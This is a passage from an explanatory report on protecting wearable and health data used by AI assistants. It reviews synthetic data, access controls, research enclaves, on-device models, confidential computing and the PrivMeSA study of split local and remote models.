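| Synthetic, ε = 1 | +0.13 | 0.39 |
| Synthetic, ε = 2 | −0.03 | 0.61 |
| Synthetic, ε = 5 | −0.32 | 0.68 |
| Synthetic, ε = 10 | −0.21 | 0.69 |
| Synthetic, ε = 20 | −0.94 | 0.64 |
| Synthetic, ε = 100 | −0.68 | 0.73 |

At ε = 1, the most private setting, the link between sleep and stress has the wrong sign, so a researcher would conclude that students are more stressed after sleeping more. Ghasemizade and colleagues recommend ε = 5 as a balance, but the estimated effect at that setting is only about a third of its real size. The estimates also vary erratically as ε rises, which suggests that the results from a single synthetic file depend partly on chance.

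The evidence on privacy is weak. The researchers tested whether an attacker using synthetic files made at ε = 10 could tell that each of eight chosen records had been in the original data. The attack did little or no better than guessing. They conclude that ε = 5 is fairly conservative, but testing eight records with one simple attack cannot establish that. If ε applies to each weekly row, the bound on privacy loss for a student with ten rows would be ten times as high.

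The method cannot handle free text either, so the researchers left out written answers. A food diary or mood journal processed this way would lose most of its content.

Synthetic data can still be useful for training models. In *Generating Synthetic Health Sensor Data for Privacy-Preserving Wearable Stress Detection*, Lange, Wenzlitschke and Rahm (2024) generated synthetic smartwatch readings of moments of stress and found that adding them to the training data significantly improved stress detection.

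### Copied sequences and failed attacks

A common privacy check compares each synthetic row with the closest real row, but it can miss copying in data recorded over time. Many people have a day with 8,900 steps and a heart rate of 56, so one such row is harmless. A synthetic week that repeats a real user's first three step counts in order looks much more like a copy. *Seq2Synth* (2026) proposes scores that check for matches at the same point in time and for repeated sequences.

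An attack may also fail because of its own flaws rather than because the data are safe. *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data* (2026) reports attacks on synthetic hospital records that scored exactly 0.5, no better than guessing, even when a model had learned from only 25 patients. The attack flagged nobody as a member of the training data, including the patients who were in it. This could mean that the synthetic data were safe or that the attack was badly calibrated.

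### Permissions by data type, role and purpose

Access control means rules, enforced by software, on who or what may read which data and for what purpose. The rules for user 48213 might look like this:

| Who asks | What they may read | Purpose | When permission ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep clinic | Bedtimes and heart rate | Treating poor sleep | After 90 days |
| Running coach's app | Workouts and daily steps | Planning training | On race day |
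| Assistant | Meals | Planning this week's dinners | At the end of the chat |
| Support engineer | Entries affected by a fault | Fixing the fault | After 24 hours |

The software checks every request against the whole row. If the coach's app requests mood scores, or steps the day after the race, the software rejects the request. This is less convenient for the user, who has to set the rules and may get worse answers when the assistant cannot read something relevant.

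Purpose is the hardest condition of access to enforce. Software can verify that someone works at the clinic, but an employee could enter "treatment" as the reason and look up a neighbour's records. An audit log of who opened what, when and for what stated reason can expose this afterwards, but only if somebody reviews the log and staff cannot edit it.

Expiry dates have limits too. They stop new requests but do not remove copies that already exist, such as meals quoted in a chat.

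### Controlling access to research data

Hallaj and colleagues compare three ways of giving access to research files. With open sharing, almost anyone can download the data. With controlled access, a committee reviews each application, which reduces misuse but can cause delays and exclude people without a trusted employer. In a secure research environment, or enclave, researchers analyse the data on the host's computers and cannot take it away. This is probably the safest of the three, but someone has to pay for the computing, and combining data from different studies is harder.

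The AI-READI project collects glucose, activity, heart and other data from people with and without type 2 diabetes. It tries to keep downloads quick while discouraging misuse. Users must prove their identity, accept a licence that forbids re-identification, and confirm its main terms word by word. The project publishes users' names and intended uses, and puts a traceable watermark in each user's files. The public version leaves out sex, ethnicity, postcode and medication. The project withholds sex and ethnicity partly to prevent findings that could stigmatise a group.

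By April 2025, users had accessed the data 422 times. Hallaj and colleagues had no results yet on how much misuse these steps prevent. Most of these steps rely on deterrence, and a user who ignores the licence still has the files. The identity check also shuts out many people who do not work at a university.

### A provider that holds the keys

None of these controls restrains a provider that runs the software and holds the decryption keys, because it can give its staff a new role, extend a permission or add a purpose. OpenAI added a purpose with its November change on training.

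Encryption does not prevent misuse by a recipient who is allowed to read the data, as *Artificial intelligence for intimate apparel fit and comfort* notes in a discussion of body measurements. Laws, contracts and outside audits can lead to penalties for a provider afterwards, but the only technical way to prevent misuse is to never give the provider readable data.

### Models that run on the user's own device

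The simplest way to keep diet, sleep, activity and mood records from the provider is to run the assistant on the user's phone or home computer. A court could not then order the company to produce the records, and a breach at the provider would expose none of them, but a partner who knows the device's passcode could still read them all.

Several research groups have built such systems:

- *Affective Agent* (2026) is a design for a wearable assistant that uses a language model with fewer than a billion parameters. It only decides whether to intervene, wait or do nothing.
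- Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *HiMe*, describe an open-source assistant for data from many kinds of wearable, which people can run on their own computers.
- *MobileFineTuner* (2025) reports a three-month trial in which 28 students used an assistant that ran on their phones and learned from their smartwatch records there.

These projects show that on-device assistants are feasible, but not that they match cloud assistants. Small models make more mistakes. In Cui and colleagues' test, the 9-billion-parameter Nemotron-Nano got 67% of the template questions right, compared with 94% for the best models. The researchers say Llama 4 Maverick's score of 75% suggests that local use may be feasible, but that model has about 400 billion parameters in total, far too many for a phone.

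Training a model on the phone also creates a new sensitive file. If the model adapts to a student's sleep records, the part that changes may retain traces of them, so deleting only the records could leave some of the information behind.

### Apple's and Google's sealed servers

Confidential computing is meant to give a large cloud model the privacy of a local one. The server decrypts a request only inside a protected area that the operator's staff cannot inspect. Before sending the request, the phone checks cryptographic proof of which software the server is running, a step called attestation. It sends the data only if the proof matches approved software.

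Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, handles requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple designed the servers to delete each request after answering it and to prevent staff from inspecting them while they run. Apple publishes the server software so outside researchers can examine it, and iPhones send requests only to servers running a published version. Google's Private AI Compute, announced in November 2025, uses similar protections to run Gemini models on Google's own chips.

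Tests have found weaknesses in this kind of system. The security firm NCC Group reviewed Google's version and found that the timing of traffic could, under some conditions, help reveal which user had sent a request. Google considered the risk low because many people use the system at once. In 2025, university researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secret keys from protected areas on Intel and AMD processors using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a cloud operator has but an outside thief rarely does. It did not target Apple's or Google's own chips.

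Confidential computing also makes a provider's work harder, because staff cannot read conversations to fix errors or investigate abuse, and the company cannot use them for training. If the assistant keeps a memory between conversations, the provider would have to encrypt it with a key only the user holds. Confidential computing also does not protect what the assistant sends to others. If the assistant mentions the user's insomnia in a message to a hotel, the hotel can read it.

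### Splitting work between a local and a remote model

A third approach keeps the full record on a trusted device and uses a stronger remote model for help. *Personalization of Large Foundation Models for Health Interventions* (2026) proposes a design in which raw wearable data stays on the phone and the server receives embeddings. According to the paper, the server could not easily reconstruct the original readings from these embeddings. But Apple's and Google's classifiers for pregnancy and depression work directly from embeddings, so this design could prevent a leak of heart rates and still let a company infer sensitive conditions.

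Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PrivMeSA*, tested a system in which local and remote models communicate in words. The local model acts as an emergency department doctor and has the patient's full record. It can consult three remote specialists, all versions of GPT-5.6 Luna, which see only what it sends. The specialists may ask for more information, and two of them ask about personal matters such as the patient's employer or household.

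The researchers used real, de-identified hospital records and added invented names, addresses, jobs and relatives. After each visit, another model extracted details such as age, vital signs and symptoms from all the messages sent to the specialists. They then counted how many of the hospital's 205,504 emergency patients matched all of those details. They treated a patient as re-identifiable if ten or fewer patients matched, a threshold based on a US government rule for publishing health statistics.

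They also combined the messages from each patient's visits. If 500 people fit the messages from one visit and 400 fit those from another, perhaps only three fit both. The table compares PrivMeSA with instructing the local model to protect privacy and with PAPILLON, an earlier method that rewrites each message before sending it.

| Local model | Method | Average accuracy | Visits that revealed a personal detail | Re-identifiable from one visit | Re-identifiable from all visits |
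|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | Instructions | 56.4% | 94.3% | 48% | 92% |
| Gemma 4 12B | Rewriting | 52.6% | 21.2% | 1% | 8% |
| Gemma 4 12B | PrivMeSA | 59.2% | 0.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | Instructions | 42.5% | 98.0% | 74% | 99% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | Rewriting | 42.0% | 79.9% | 42% | 91% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | PrivMeSA | 58.3% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |

Accuracy is the average over three tasks: predicting the diagnosis, whether the patient would go home, and whether the hospital would record a procedure. In one case, the patient was an 81-year-old woman who was short of breath. The model given only instructions described her in enough detail to narrow the possible patients to two. PrivMeSA called her an older adult and refused to give her work history, which left 22,799 possible patients.

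PrivMeSA's advantage comes mainly from training. The researchers rewarded the local model for answering correctly, withholding personal details and revealing so little that many patients could still fit the description. Without this training, the same system revealed a personal detail in 90.3% of visits. A version trained with specialists that never asked personal questions revealed a personal detail in 80.8% of visits with specialists that did. The protection may therefore fail against kinds of question that were not in the training.

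Protecting privacy reduced accuracy only slightly. A remote model with the full record scored 62.3%, about three points more than PrivMeSA with Gemma. A trained Gemma scored 56.2% without consulting the specialists, so a hospital willing to lose another three points could avoid sending any data. Consulting the specialists made a larger difference for diagnosis, raising accuracy from 30.5% to 38.0%.

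PrivMeSA also saves general lessons from the specialists' answers, without the patient's details, and checks those lessons before asking another question. In a longer test, this reduced messages to the specialists by 15% with no loss of accuracy.

The zeros in the table may understate the risk. The main test covered 100 patients, so finding no re-identifications is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. The researchers also counted a personal detail as revealed only if a message contained distinctive words from it. A hint such as "she looks after patients at night" would not have counted as revealing that she is a nurse.

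Lifestyle records would be a harder test. Each patient in the study had three to ten visits, whereas someone might consult a health assistant every day. If each conversation revealed one new, independent fact true of half the population, fifteen conversations would narrow 205,504 people to about six.

The specialists receive messages from a hospital with many thousands of patients, but a consumer assistant on a phone normally sends them from one user's account. However vague the messages are, the provider knows whose account they came from unless the system also hides the sender.
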